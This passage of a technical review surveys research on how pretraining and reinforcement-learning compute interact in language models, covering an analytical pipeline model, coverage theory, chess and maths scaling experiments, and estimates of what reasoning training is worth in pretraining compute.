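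Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, follow pretraining, SFT and RL through a model simple enough for them to derive approximate equations of learning, which they also use to divide a compute budget. Simulations closely match the equations. The stages work as follows:

1. **Pretraining.** The inputs are long lists of random numbers. Some directions in this space carry signal and vary strongly, while the rest carry weaker noise. A linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns from unlabelled examples which directions vary most. With limited data it gets these directions slightly wrong and loses some of the signal.
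2. **SFT.** The task is a series of T yes-or-no decisions. A fixed teacher, which has access to the full signal, determines the right answers. The student is a perceptron, which takes a weighted sum of the compressed inputs and answers according to its sign. It receives a label for every decision and adjusts its weights when it disagrees. Some labels are wrong.
3. **RL.** The same student receives a reward only if all T decisions are right, and it then adjusts its weights to favour the decisions it made. If any decision is wrong, nothing changes.

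Pretraining supplies the compressed inputs but no weights for the task, so a student with random weights guesses, however good its inputs are. With T = 12, it earns a reward once in 4,096 episodes on average. Accuracy barely improves at first, but each gain makes rewards more frequent, so accuracy later rises quickly.

SFT shortens the plateau because the student learns from every decision without waiting for a perfect episode. Once SFT has raised step accuracy to 70 percent, the student earns a reward about once in 72 episodes. Patel and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real language model, the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The model's reward improved faster when RL started from SFT checkpoints than with RL alone, where it stayed near zero at first. In the simplified model, longer SFT also lowers the error that RL eventually reaches,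 at least when the learning rate is tuned throughout and the overall size of the weights is fixed.

A looser reward also shortens the plateau. If eight correct decisions out of ten are enough to earn the reward, accuracy initially rises 36 times as fast at a constant learning rate. But later progress is slower, because the student still earns rewards for episodes that contain mistakes.

The quality of pretraining limits how far the later stages can go. SFT and RL see only the compressed inputs, so they can't recover the signal that the autoencoder lost. If it lost a small fraction f of the variation on which the teacher bases its decisions, even the best student will disagree with the teacher on about √f/π of them. This fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/α, where α is now the number of pretraining examples per input dimension. For large α, the lowest possible error is therefore about

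Δ√(1 − ρ) / (π(1 − Δ)) × α^(−1/2)

Here ρ is the share of directions that carry signal, and Δ is the variance of the noise relative to that of the signal. With the values Patel and colleagues mostly use, ρ = 0.2 and Δ = 0.1, the floor is about 1.6 percent at α = 4 and 0.8 percent at α = 16. Halving it takes four times as much pretraining data. The final errors of SFT and RL are higher than this floor but fall at the same rate in the main set-up. Noisy labels can impose a separate limit. If the size of the weights is not constrained, SFT with 5 percent of its labels wrong ends with an error of about 14 percent even with unlimited pretraining data.

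For any target below the floor, no amount of RL can make up for the missing pretraining. As the developer cuts pretraining toward that limit, each further cut takes rapidly increasing amounts of RL to offset, which makes the two inputs complements.

This conclusion depends heavily on the simplifying assumption that the representation stays frozen after pretraining. RL on a language model usually updates all the parameters, so it could in principle repair features that pretraining learned badly. Patel and colleagues defend the assumption by citing evidence that fine-tuning tends to preserve pretrained representations, and the success of methods that train only a small number of parameters. But much longer RL runs might change representations more than ordinary fine-tuning does.

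The model is also a single layer at each stage and treats the decisions in an episode as independent. Its RL rule updates on every success without comparing attempts within a group, so unlike GRPO, it still has a learning signal on problems that the student always solves. The model therefore includes the main reason to expect pretraining and RL compute to be complements on hard tasks, but not the main reason to expect them to be substitutes on easy ones.

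In a second version of the model, prior training supplies skills as well as inputs. The task combines several skills, and RL reaches 99 percent of maximum performance exponentially faster as the student's initial proficiency rises. RL strengthens the skills the task uses and largely preserves the others. This version is closer to a language model, which learns many skills during pretraining.

### Where the first correct answers come from

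Next-token prediction doesn't use the checker that scores answers during reinforcement learning, but it can still give a base model a useful chance of producing answers that pass. Theories of coverage explain how. A model covers an answer if the answer is probable enough under the model for repeated sampling to find it.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this by drawing a question x and an answer y from the distribution behind the training data. They then compare the answer's probability under that distribution with its probability under the model. For k attempts, the coverage profile is

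Cov_k = Pr[π_data(y|x) / π_model(y|x) ≥ k]

This is the share of answers to which the model gives at most 1/k of their probability under the data distribution, so lower is better. Suppose a correct solution to the divisor problem has a probability of 1 in 10 under the data distribution and 1 in 1,000 under the model. The ratio is 100, so the model does not cover that solution at k = 50 but does at k = 200.

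Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for success with best-of-k sampling, in which a model makes k attempts and a checker picks the best. When answers are either right or wrong, this method's success rate is pass@k.

Pretraining improves coverage because of the logarithm in its loss. If a model gives an answer 1/k of the probability it should, its loss is higher by ln k each time that answer appears. If it did this for many answers, another model would fit the data better. For relatively simple classes of models, Chen and colleagues show that the share of answers left uncovered falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples and barely depends on answer length.

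The loss is a less reliable guide. Let K be the model's excess loss over a perfect predictor, summed over a whole answer. If the data distribution has a constant chance of success, about exp(K/ε) attempts are enough to reduce the performance shortfall to ε. By this rule, halving K would reduce a million attempts to a thousand. But K usually grows with the length of the answer, so the rule can greatly overestimate the number of attempts needed. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the excess loss kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. More pretraining can therefore improve prediction without giving RL a better starting point.

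Chen and colleagues' main theorem assumes that some model in the class being trained matches the data distribution exactly. It describes the best-fitting model, which a practical training run may not find. To apply the theorem to a task, they also assume that good answers have a reasonable probability under the data distribution and that pretraining and the task draw on the same distribution of questions. Their proofs are about best-of-k sampling, and they acknowledge that the minimum conditions for RL are still unclear.

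*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) defines a coverage coefficient as the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the best trained model to its probability under the base model. This is roughly the number of attempts the base model needs before it happens to produce a good answer. The paper counts the answers an algorithm generates separately from those it sends to the checker.

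Their lower bound applies to any algorithm that uses far fewer checks than there are possible answers. In the worst case, such an algorithm must generate at least about as many attempts as the coverage coefficient, up to a cap that depends on how strongly training penalizes departures from the base model. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that generates many attempts but checks only the informative ones, so the number of checks need not grow with the coefficient. In their framework, a better base model therefore saves compute on generation, which is also the slow part of RL in practice.

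The theorem assumes that training changes only the final layer and leaves the features fixed, that the reward includes the penalty for moving away from the base model, and that the algorithm learns about the model only by sampling from it. The proof constructs a problem with one hidden good answer, so an algorithm must either search an enormous space of parameter settings or keep sampling until that answer appears. Real tasks may have more structure to exploit, so the theorem doesn't settle whether RL can find answers that the base model lacked.

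Training on parts of an answer can greatly reduce the computation needed. Suppose the best model makes each of ten choices twice as likely as the base model does. It then makes the whole answer 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely, which matches the number of attempts per success in the ten-step example at 50 percent step accuracy. Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm that returns to partial answers and explores from there. The computation it needs depends on the ratio of 2 for each choice and grows only polynomially with the number of choices. The algorithm requires a further assumption about the form of the best model, and they present it as a proof of concept.

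*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses a related idea for problems that a model almost never solves. It starts the model partway through a reference solution, which usually raises the success rate enough to produce both right and wrong attempts. This can make RL useful on a weaker base model, but it requires reference solutions, which replace part of what pretraining would have provided.

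## Experiments that vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together

Coverage theory and the simplified model from Patel and colleagues both suggest that pretraining and RL compute are complements on hard tasks, but neither shows how large the effect is when training updates all of a network's parameters. In July 2026, Shen and colleagues measured the size of the effect with their small chess models.

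### The chess experiment

Chess can be written with a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a marker for events such as check or castling. Human games are plentiful, and a program can check every answer exactly.

For pretraining, Shen and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens of games played in 2022 on Lichess, a free chess site. The players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, ran from 800 to 3000. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, over a thousandfold range of compute.

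SFT then taught the models to reason before moving by writing out possible continuations of the game, without any English. To build the training examples, Shen and colleagues had a pretrained model with 200 million parameters propose eight first moves for each puzzle and play out several lines from each. They merged these lines into a tree and wrote out its branches one after another. On 33,000 puzzles, the models learned to write such a trace and then choose the line in it that a chess engine judged best.

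They used GRPO for RL, with groups of eight attempts per puzzle on about 62,000 puzzles. An attempt earned a reward only if every move matched the solution. They ran RL for 1,000 to 5,000 steps from 36 base models, which had 20, 50, 200 or 680 million parameters and were pretrained on different numbers of tokens. Because they tested each model at many points during RL, the 36 runs give nearly the full grid needed to draw an isoquant.

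The test set has 1,480 puzzles in five difficulty bands. The main analysis uses the third and fourth bands, rated 1600 to 2400, where none of the models came near a perfect score.

### A joint law for both stages

Other researchers have fitted RL progress with an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. Most of the chess runs ended before their curves levelled off, so Shen and colleagues approximated each one with a straight line in the logarithm of RL compute. They then related the height and slope of these lines to pretraining:

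R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C − log C_ref)

R is pass@1, L is the pretraining loss on held-out games, and C is RL compute. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and logarithms are base 10. C_ref is a reference level of RL compute, set at 10^20 FLOPs. f gives pass@1 at C_ref, and g gives how much each tenfold increase in RL compute adds to pass@1.

The fitted f is an exponential, f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85L), so each equal drop in loss adds more to the score than the last. The rank correlation between loss and score is −0.93 at 10^16 FLOPs of RL and −0.99 at 10^20 (−1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher score). An exponential function of pretraining loss explains 98 percent of the variation in scores at the reference level, but only 70 percent before RL.

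The slope g, which is the gain in pass@1 per tenfold increase in RL compute, is linear in the logs of pretraining tokens (T) and parameters (N). Shen and colleagues refitted it four times, leaving out one model size each time. Across these fits, a tenfold increase in pretraining tokens raised the slope by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, while a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

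A developer with ten times the pretraining compute would normally use it to increase both model size and training tokens. In chess, the best split is a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on 2.3 times as many tokens. On these coefficients, the slope then rises by about 1.2 points.

The table shows the fitted pass@1, in percent, for three base models with illustrative losses, each at three amounts of RL compute. The values come from the fits for f at different reference levels. The last two columns compare the results at the first and third amounts.

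| Pretraining loss | 10^18 FLOPs | 10^19 FLOPs | 10^20 FLOPs | Gain, points | Gain, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 | 9.1 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 5.1 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 24.2 | 7.6 | 0.47 |

The base model with a loss of 0.50 starts 7.5 percentage points ahead of the one with a loss of 0.55. Its lead grows to 8.8 points with ten times as much RL and to 10 points with a hundred times as much. Measured in percentage points, this growing lead fits the multiplicative reading.

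### Does the interaction survive a change of scale?

In log-odds, the better base models gain slightly less than the weaker ones, so the positive interaction disappears. It remains when performance is measured as negative log error, where the base model at 0.50 gains 0.09 and the one at 0.55 gains 0.06.

Shen and colleagues' derivation suggests why accuracy and log-odds disagree. An S-shaped curve is shallow near the starting score and near the ceiling, and steepest in between. A model scoring 17 percent is further up the steep part than one scoring 9 percent, so it gains more points from the same increase in log-odds. Bay and Yearick's factor p(1 − p), which converts changes in log-odds into changes in accuracy, is 1.7 times as large at 17 percent as at 9. The gain in points is only about 1.5 times as large, so the position on the curve is enough to account for the steeper slope.

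Comparing combinations of pretraining and RL compute that reach the same score (an isoquant) avoids the choice of scale. The base with a loss of 0.55 reaches 14.2 percent with 10^20 FLOPs of RL. According to the same fits, a base would need a loss of about 0.531 to reach that score with 10^19 FLOPs, and about 0.512 with 10^18. These losses can be converted into pretraining compute using Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, which Shen and colleagues fitted to their chess models, finding a floor of 0.412. When pretraining compute P is well divided between parameters and tokens, the loss above this floor shrinks in proportion to P^(−0.25).

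Under that conversion, raising RL compute from 10^18 to 10^19 FLOPs makes up for a 2.0-fold cut in pretraining compute. Raising it from 10^19 to 10^20 makes up for a further 1.8-fold cut. Pretraining compute therefore gets a little harder to replace as it becomes scarcer, which gives an elasticity of substitution of about 0.95.

That makes pretraining and RL compute complements, but only barely. An error of half a percentage point in one of the fitted scores would be enough to bring the elasticity to one, and the typical error is larger. The chess results are therefore hard to tell apart from a Cobb–Douglas function over the range where the straight-line law holds. In these results, a tenfold increase in RL compute replaces only half the pretraining.

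### Ceilings, errors and pass@16

The straight lines leave out the ceiling, which could make the two inputs much stronger complements. Shen and colleagues could estimate it only for the 20-million-parameter models, whose curves had begun to flatten. They fitted S-shaped curves to ten runs, this time combining the four easier bands. The ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. A linear fit on pretraining loss explains 90 percent of the variation in the ceilings.

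If those estimates are right, no amount of RL compute can raise a base model with a ceiling of 0.12 to a score of 0.30. But the fitted ceilings are extrapolations, and ten small models are limited evidence for a general rule. Estimating ceilings for the larger models would take about ten times as much RL compute per run.

The flattening also affects the main law. Even 5,000 steps of full-length attempts on a 20-million-parameter model use less than 10^19 FLOPs by Shen and colleagues' count. The small models' scores at the reference level of 10^20 are therefore straight-line projections, and their real curves would probably have levelled off by then. The projections may overstate the small models' scores, and they make the near-perfect correlation at 10^20 less impressive than it looks.

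To test the law's predictions, Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time, refitted f and g, and predicted the missing run. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points, and it fell to 1.0 point when they used the run's measured loss instead of predicting that too. When they left out every run of one model size, the error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter models, the only case that required predicting a larger model from smaller ones. On four extra runs at 32 and 410 million parameters, the error was 2.3 points. Both runs at 410 million ended with higher scores and steeper slopes than the law predicted, so the law may understate what larger models gain.

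A mistake in the SFT code, however, may exaggerate the effect of model size. Shen and colleagues meant to adjust how the models encode position when they extended the context from 1,024 to 3,072 tokens, but the code did not apply the adjustment. Correcting the mistake improves scores after SFT, especially for smaller models, so the main runs put small models at a disadvantage.

The choice of puzzles also affects the measured slopes. On the easiest band of puzzles, the models with 200 and 680 million parameters scored nearly perfectly, which flattened their slopes.

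RL raised pass@16 mainly for the 20-million-parameter models, and most of their gain came early in the run. For larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during RL, and spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised it more. An analysis of individual moves suggests that this is because RL reinforces wrong moves as well as some correct moves that the model had given low probability.

### The same pattern in maths

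Chess allows exact checking and requires no knowledge of the world, so Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment on maths problems with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They pretrained it on 200 billion tokens, 70 percent of them from a collection of mathematical web pages. They took 14 checkpoints from this run, the earliest after 10 billion tokens, and briefly pretrained each one further while lowering the learning rate to zero, as at the end of a complete run. They then trained each checkpoint with one pass of SFT on about 860,000 worked solutions and up to 3,000 steps of GRPO on 24,900 problems.

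Both chess results appeared again. Pretraining loss predicted the score after RL, and the prediction was tighter at higher RL compute. The slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. The positive interaction in accuracy therefore also occurs outside chess.

However, the experiment varied only the number of tokens, and most of those tokens were maths, so a checkpoint with ten times the pretraining had also seen ten times as much mathematical text. Similarly, chess models with more pretraining had seen more chess, because every pretraining token came from chess games. Neither experiment can separate the benefit of more pretraining from the benefit of more training on the subject of the RL tasks.

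### More relevant data or a larger model

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, came closer to separating the two. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them maths, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained the checkpoints with RL alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by RL, and compared the results. All runs continued until scores stopped improving, so the experiment measures how high RL can raise scores from each checkpoint under one recipe, rather than how fast it raises them, which is what the chess law measures.

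On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, RL applied after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining raised pass@1 from about 2 to about 18 percent. From 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone did as well as SFT followed by RL.

The earliest results are less reliable than they appear. Some runs from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens barely improved on the test, although their training rewards looked almost identical to those of successful runs. This instability disappeared after 10 billion tokens. According to the companion blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the team ran RL four times from each early checkpoint, with different random seeds, and reported the best run. The average gain is therefore smaller than 16 points, and a developer starting from such an early checkpoint would have to plan for several attempts.

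On the harder MATH problems, RL alone still improved every checkpoint but remained behind SFT followed by RL. Bansal and colleagues then tried two ways of strengthening the base:

| Base model | Approximate pretraining FLOPs | Effect on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 1B parameters, 50B tokens | 3.0 × 10^20 | Starting point for the comparison |
| 1B parameters, about 10B extra tokens of maths and reasoning | 3.6 × 10^20 | RL gains much more |
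| 4B parameters, the original 50B tokens | 1.2 × 10^21 | Higher scores before and after RL, but no larger gain |

The extra data added a fifth to the pretraining compute and roughly doubled the amount of maths data, while the larger model took four times the compute. Only the extra data increased the gain from RL. In terms of the three readings, relevant data interacted positively with RL on this benchmark, while the effect of model size was roughly additive.

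The comparison puts the larger model at some disadvantage. It was trained on 50 billion tokens for 4 billion parameters, or 12.5 tokens per parameter, well short of the usual 20, while the smaller model had 50 tokens per parameter. The larger model may have had too little training to make use of its size. Bansal and colleagues also tested each base model with eight worked examples in the prompt and each RL model with none, so the measured gains include learning to answer without examples.

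They also tested whether more attempts per problem could make up for a weak base model in RL. They picked problems that the model had solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts, and trained with groups of 5 or 64 attempts per problem. Larger groups extract more from each problem, but both sizes ended at similar scores, and the groups of 5 used less compute to get there.

### Saturating gains in EvoLM

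Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, covered more of the training pipeline a year earlier, with over 100 models of mainly 1 and 4 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on up to 320 billion tokens of educational web text, with little emphasis on maths. Most models then went through continued pretraining, which is further next-token prediction on a chosen subject. This phase used 42 billion tokens of maths mixed with 8 billion of the original text. SFT and RL on maths problems followed. The RL algorithm was proximal policy optimisation, the older method that GRPO simplifies.

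Qi and colleagues report average accuracy on maths problems before and after RL for five of these bases. The compute column covers only the general pretraining, because the maths phase used the same number of tokens for every base.

| Base model | General pretraining FLOPs | Before RL | After RL | Gain, points | Gain, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 80B tokens | 4.8 × 10^20 | 12.1% | 18.0% | 5.9 | 0.47 |
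| 1B, 160B tokens | 9.6 × 10^20 | 12.8% | 17.5% | 4.7 | 0.37 |
| 1B, 320B tokens | 1.9 × 10^21 | 14.1% | 20.1% | 6.0 | 0.43 |
| 4B, 80B tokens | 1.9 × 10^21 | 11.3% | 15.7% | 4.4 | 0.38 |
| 4B, 160B tokens | 3.8 × 10^21 | 22.0% | 27.8% | 5.8 | 0.31 |

The gain in points shows no trend across an eightfold range of pretraining compute, which fits the additive reading. Measured in log-odds, the strongest base model gained the least. The 4-billion-parameter models needed about four times as many FLOPs per RL token, so they would probably have gained less with equal RL compute.

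General pretraining is still useful. The larger model pretrained on 160 billion tokens scored 22 percent before RL, more than any of the other four models scored after RL. With 80 billion tokens, the larger model was no better than the smaller one, and Qi and colleagues conclude that extra size helps only once the model has enough data.

Returns to each stage also diminished. For the 1-billion-parameter models after SFT, the accuracy of a majority vote among sixteen answers rose from 8 to 15 percent as pretraining grew from 20 to 80 billion tokens, but only to 17 percent at 320 billion. RL raised these scores, but they still leveled off as pretraining grew. On a fixed base model, gains from longer RL runs also leveled off, after 8 to 16 passes through 100,000 problems.

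By contrast, more maths in continued pretraining tended to increase the gain from RL. Without any maths at this stage, RL sometimes left majority-vote accuracy and pass@16 lower than they were after SFT alone. This agrees with what Bansal and colleagues found when they added maths to the original pretraining mix.

### Why the experiments report different gains

The studies seem to conflict over model size mostly because some of them couldn't detect small effects. In the chess law, a model four times as large gains an extra 0.2 to 0.8 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute. Bansal and colleagues and Qi and colleagues compared too few models to detect an effect that small. Four times as many tokens would add about one point in chess, which could be hard to see in EvoLM, where the gains vary by up to 1.6 points in no clear order. The chess coefficients may not apply to language, and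 Shen and colleagues warn against using them that way, but they show that similar gains across models are compatible with a modest positive interaction.

The effect of relevant data is too large to be explained by the increase in tokens alone. Under the chess law, a fifth more tokens would add only about 0.1 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, whereas the extra maths made a substantial difference on MATH, so the content of the added text mattered more than its amount. A single figure for pretraining compute hides this difference. The interaction with RL can be positive or close to zero, depending on whether the extra compute goes into data that resembles the RL tasks.

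How the experimenters obtained their weaker base models also affects the comparison. Qi and colleagues compared models trained in full on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points in a 160-billion-token run. After SFT, the full 40-billion-token model solved 18.0 percent of the easiest MATH problems in at least one of sixteen attempts, while the checkpoint solved 9.4 percent. The checkpoint probably did worse because its learning rate had not yet fallen. Bansal and colleagues used checkpoints of this kind, so their early base models may be weaker than models trained in full on the same number of tokens. Shen and colleagues gave each maths checkpoint a final training phase to avoid this problem.

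The results differ most on whether RL widens the range of problems a model can solve. In chess, pass@16 barely changed for the larger models. In EvoLM, pass@16 rose by 9 to 13 points on all five bases, although it fell again when RL ran for more than about four passes through the data. Bansal and colleagues found that RL applied directly to a base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but RL after SFT raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions during SFT, which left it little to discover during RL. EvoLM used separate problems for SFT and RL, which may be why RL still raised pass@16 there.

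## Whether reinforcement learning is worth more on a larger model

The language models in those experiments had at most 4 billion parameters. Whether the larger ones gained more from RL depended partly on the measure of gain, which could be benchmark points, the share of errors removed by the same increase in RL compute, or the multiple of its pretraining compute that a model's RL was worth.

Suppose a developer has three base models, pretrained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. After a short RL run they score 40, 60 and 76 percent. The developer then gives the first two ten times as much RL compute:

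| | Base with P = 1 | Base with P = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after short RL | 40% | 60% |
| Accuracy after ten times the RL | 60% | 76% |
| Points gained | 20 | 16 |
| Share of errors removed | 33% | 40% |
| Equivalent increase in pretraining | 10 times | 10 times |

The extra RL adds fewer points to the larger model's score but removes a larger share of its errors. It is equivalent to the same multiple of pretraining compute for both models, because it raises each one to the score that the next larger base model reaches with a short RL run. Of these three measures, only the compute multiple is independent of the score scale, as an isoquant is. It is also the hardest to measure, because it requires scores for base models larger than the one being studied.

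### Efficiency from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, Tan, Geng and colleagues measured how fast errors fall over a much wider range of model sizes. They trained 63 models with RL, starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which has seven sizes between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They used both the base models and the versions Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions, and repeated each configuration three times. They trained the models with the GRPO algorithm on more than 50,000 maths problems, in order of increasing difficulty. The main test was 500 problems held out from the same collection.

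Their law relates the error rate to RL compute:

log L = −k(N) log C + E(N)

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

L is now the share of test problems the model gets wrong, not the pretraining loss. E(N) sets the height of each model's line, and k(N), which Tan and colleagues call learning efficiency, sets its steepness. A tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies L by 10^(−k(N)). Learning efficiency rises with the number of parameters N towards a limit, K_max, and reaches half of that limit when N equals N₀. In the fit to the base models up to 32 billion parameters, K_max is 0.152 and N₀ is 17.4 billion.

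The table shows what those values imply. The final scores are measured. The last two columns are calculated backwards from those scores, assuming that the fitted slope held over the last tenfold increase in each model's RL compute.

| Parameters | k(N) | Errors removed by ten times the RL | Final pass@1 | Gain, points | Gain, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.004 | 1% | 7.0% | 0.9 | 0.15 |
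| 3B | 0.022 | 5% | 18.2% | 4.3 | 0.32 |
| 7B | 0.044 | 10% | 33.8% | 7.0 | 0.33 |
| 14B | 0.068 | 14% | 45.0% | 9.3 | 0.39 |
| 32B | 0.098 | 20% | 54.0% | 11.7 | 0.47 |
| 72B | 0.122 | 25% | 60.7% | 12.8 | 0.52 |

Larger models gain more from reinforcement learning here, whether the gain is measured in points, log-odds or the share of errors removed. In the chess experiment, the positive interaction did not hold in log-odds.

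The apparent advantage of larger models still depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. Between the smallest and largest models, the efficiency k rises about 29-fold, but the gain in log-odds rises only about 3.5-fold. The two differ because a small gain r in log-odds lowers ln L, the log of the error rate, by p × r, where p is the model's accuracy. A model that solves 7 percent of problems therefore needs almost nine times the log-odds gain of one that solves 61 percent to remove the same share of its errors. Much of the rise in k reflects larger models' higher starting scores.

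Tan and colleagues emphasize that efficiency flattens beyond 32 billion parameters, but the evidence is limited because the Qwen2.5 series has only one larger model. The law predicted that model's slope well from the smaller ones. But N₀, which determines where the flattening begins, ranges from 13 to 17 billion for the base models and from 17 to 28 billion for the instruction-tuned ones, depending on which part of the data they fit. They also give no formula for E(N), so the law predicts how steeply a new model's errors will fall, but not what score it will reach.

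In an appendix, Tan and colleagues give an alternative law in which each model's error follows an S-shaped curve. One of its terms is the largest reduction in error that RL can achieve on a model of a given size. Using the first 30 percent of each run, they estimate this maximum at 7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 19 at 7 billion, 25 at 14 billion, 33 at 32 billion and 31 at 72 billion. On these estimates, the total gain in points stops growing at about 32 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues treat the law as exploratory, partly because they don't know how pretraining affects the maximum reduction.

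### Equal compute and equal data

A tenfold increase in RL compute means more FLOPs for a larger model, because each token takes more compute. When Tan and colleagues compared base models at equal RL compute, the 32-billion-parameter model initially outperformed the 72-billion-parameter model, which could complete fewer than half as many training steps with the same FLOPs. The larger model later overtook it because its performance improved faster as compute increased.

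Wilhelm and Kao (2026) describe the same trade-off in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained only small sets of added parameters, and found that the best use of a fixed RL budget depended on the model's size, the budget's size, the type of reward and the test used to judge the result.

When Tan and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same number of problems, the larger models did better throughout. A developer short of problems therefore benefits from a larger model from the start, and can also reuse problems. With the total number of training examples fixed, repeating a smaller set up to 25 times did no significant harm, but repeating it 100 times caused overfitting.

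None of these comparisons includes pretraining compute. A developer can use them to choose which released model to train further, but choosing what size of model to pretrain also requires counting the extra compute needed to pretrain a larger one.

### Size is not the same as pretraining compute

Tan and colleagues treat the number of parameters as the only variable because the Qwen2.5 models share an architecture. They do not report how many tokens each size was pretrained on. Alibaba says it pretrained the series on up to 18 trillion tokens, which suggests that the amount of data was roughly the same for each size. If every size used all 18 trillion, pretraining compute rises in proportion to the number of parameters, by a factor of 144 from the smallest model to the largest, while the number of tokens per parameter falls from 36,000 to 250.

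The flattening could come from fixed pretraining data rather than a limit on what RL can do. When a model grows but its data don't, each increase in size improves its predictions less. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, going from 14 to 32 billion parameters on the same data lowers the loss by 0.035, and going from 32 to 72 billion lowers it by 0.026. The fitted RL efficiency, k, rises by 0.031 and 0.024 over the same steps. It doesn't flatten relative to the predicted improvement in pretraining loss, so the plateau may not appear in a model family whose data grow with model size. This is only a rough check, because the formula's constants come from different models and data.

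Tan and colleagues checked their law on Meta's Llama 3 family, whose models differ in both size and amount of pretraining data. Meta has reported about 15 trillion pretraining tokens for the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and up to 9 trillion for those with 1 and 3 billion. Tan and colleagues found that the law fitted these four models closely too, and they conclude that the scaling comes more from the optimization process than from the base model's particular properties.

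The fitted constants support that conclusion less well than the shared formula does. A tenfold increase in RL compute removes 14 to 16 percent of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's errors, compared with about 21 percent for the instruction-tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two are almost the same size, so some other difference in their training makes RL more effective on the Qwen model. In the smaller controlled experiments, relevant pretraining data made RL more effective.

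### Other subjects and other kinds of task

In Tan and colleagues' results, the advantage of larger models is limited to mathematics. After RL on maths problems, scores also rose on other maths tests, from grade-school problems to competition questions. These gains were more consistent for the larger models. Scores on programming and science questions barely changed at any size. On logic puzzles, RL made some of the larger models worse, most clearly those with 14 billion parameters.

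If that decline is real, the effect of RL rises with model size in one subject and falls in another. However, the logic test had only 200 puzzles, and the RL included no logic problems. Training on several subjects together might avoid the decline, but Tan and colleagues did not test this.

Larger models also benefit more when RL trains them directly on tasks outside mathematics. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to complete long tasks using software tools. Under each of four reward schemes, the largest model learned fastest and ended with the best performance, and its lead grew during training. When the only reward was for completing the whole task, the smallest model made little early progress, as the calculations on multi-step tasks would predict.

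RL can instead add less when pretraining already covers the RL tasks. In the synthetic experiments in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), RL added less as pretraining included more of the hard problems, and the gains were largest for models that had seen only some of them.

### Converting the gain into pretraining compute

The compute-equivalent gain gives the value of RL in units of pretraining. The calculation has four steps:

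1. Take a family of models without reasoning training, and record each one's pretraining compute and benchmark score.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that gives the score as a function of compute.
3. Take the score of a model with reasoning training, and read off the compute at which the curve reaches it.
4. Divide that figure by the compute of the same model without reasoning training.

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much pretraining compute reasoning training was worth in two companies' models. For OpenAI, they compared GPT-4o with o1-preview, two settings of o1, and o3. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1's reasoning training was worth about 9 times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. For Anthropic, they compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can think at length before answering. Across both companies and three benchmarks, the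 estimates were mostly between 1 and 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models took less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they were compared with, which would mean that reasoning training needed far less compute than pretraining for the same gain on these tests.

The gain varied by benchmark. With its longest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mock version of AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs. Mathematics and programming benefit most, probably because a program can check the answers. Benchmarks over-represent such tasks, so an average over them may overstate the gain on ordinary work.

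Ho and Berg call several parts of their own method suspect. The most serious problem for this question is that their estimate includes more than the effect of training. It also includes the gain from reasoning models writing much longer answers, and for Claude the two effects contributed about equally. Because the effects multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain leaves a factor of about three for each. The training included SFT on worked reasoning as well as RL.

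The pairs are uncertain too. OpenAI may have built o3 on the later GPT-4.1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from its predecessor in more than reasoning training. The older models on the curve improved through better algorithms as well as more compute. Crediting all of that progress to compute makes pretraining look too productive and the gain from reasoning too small. Ho and Berg also had few data points, and some models may have seen test questions during training.

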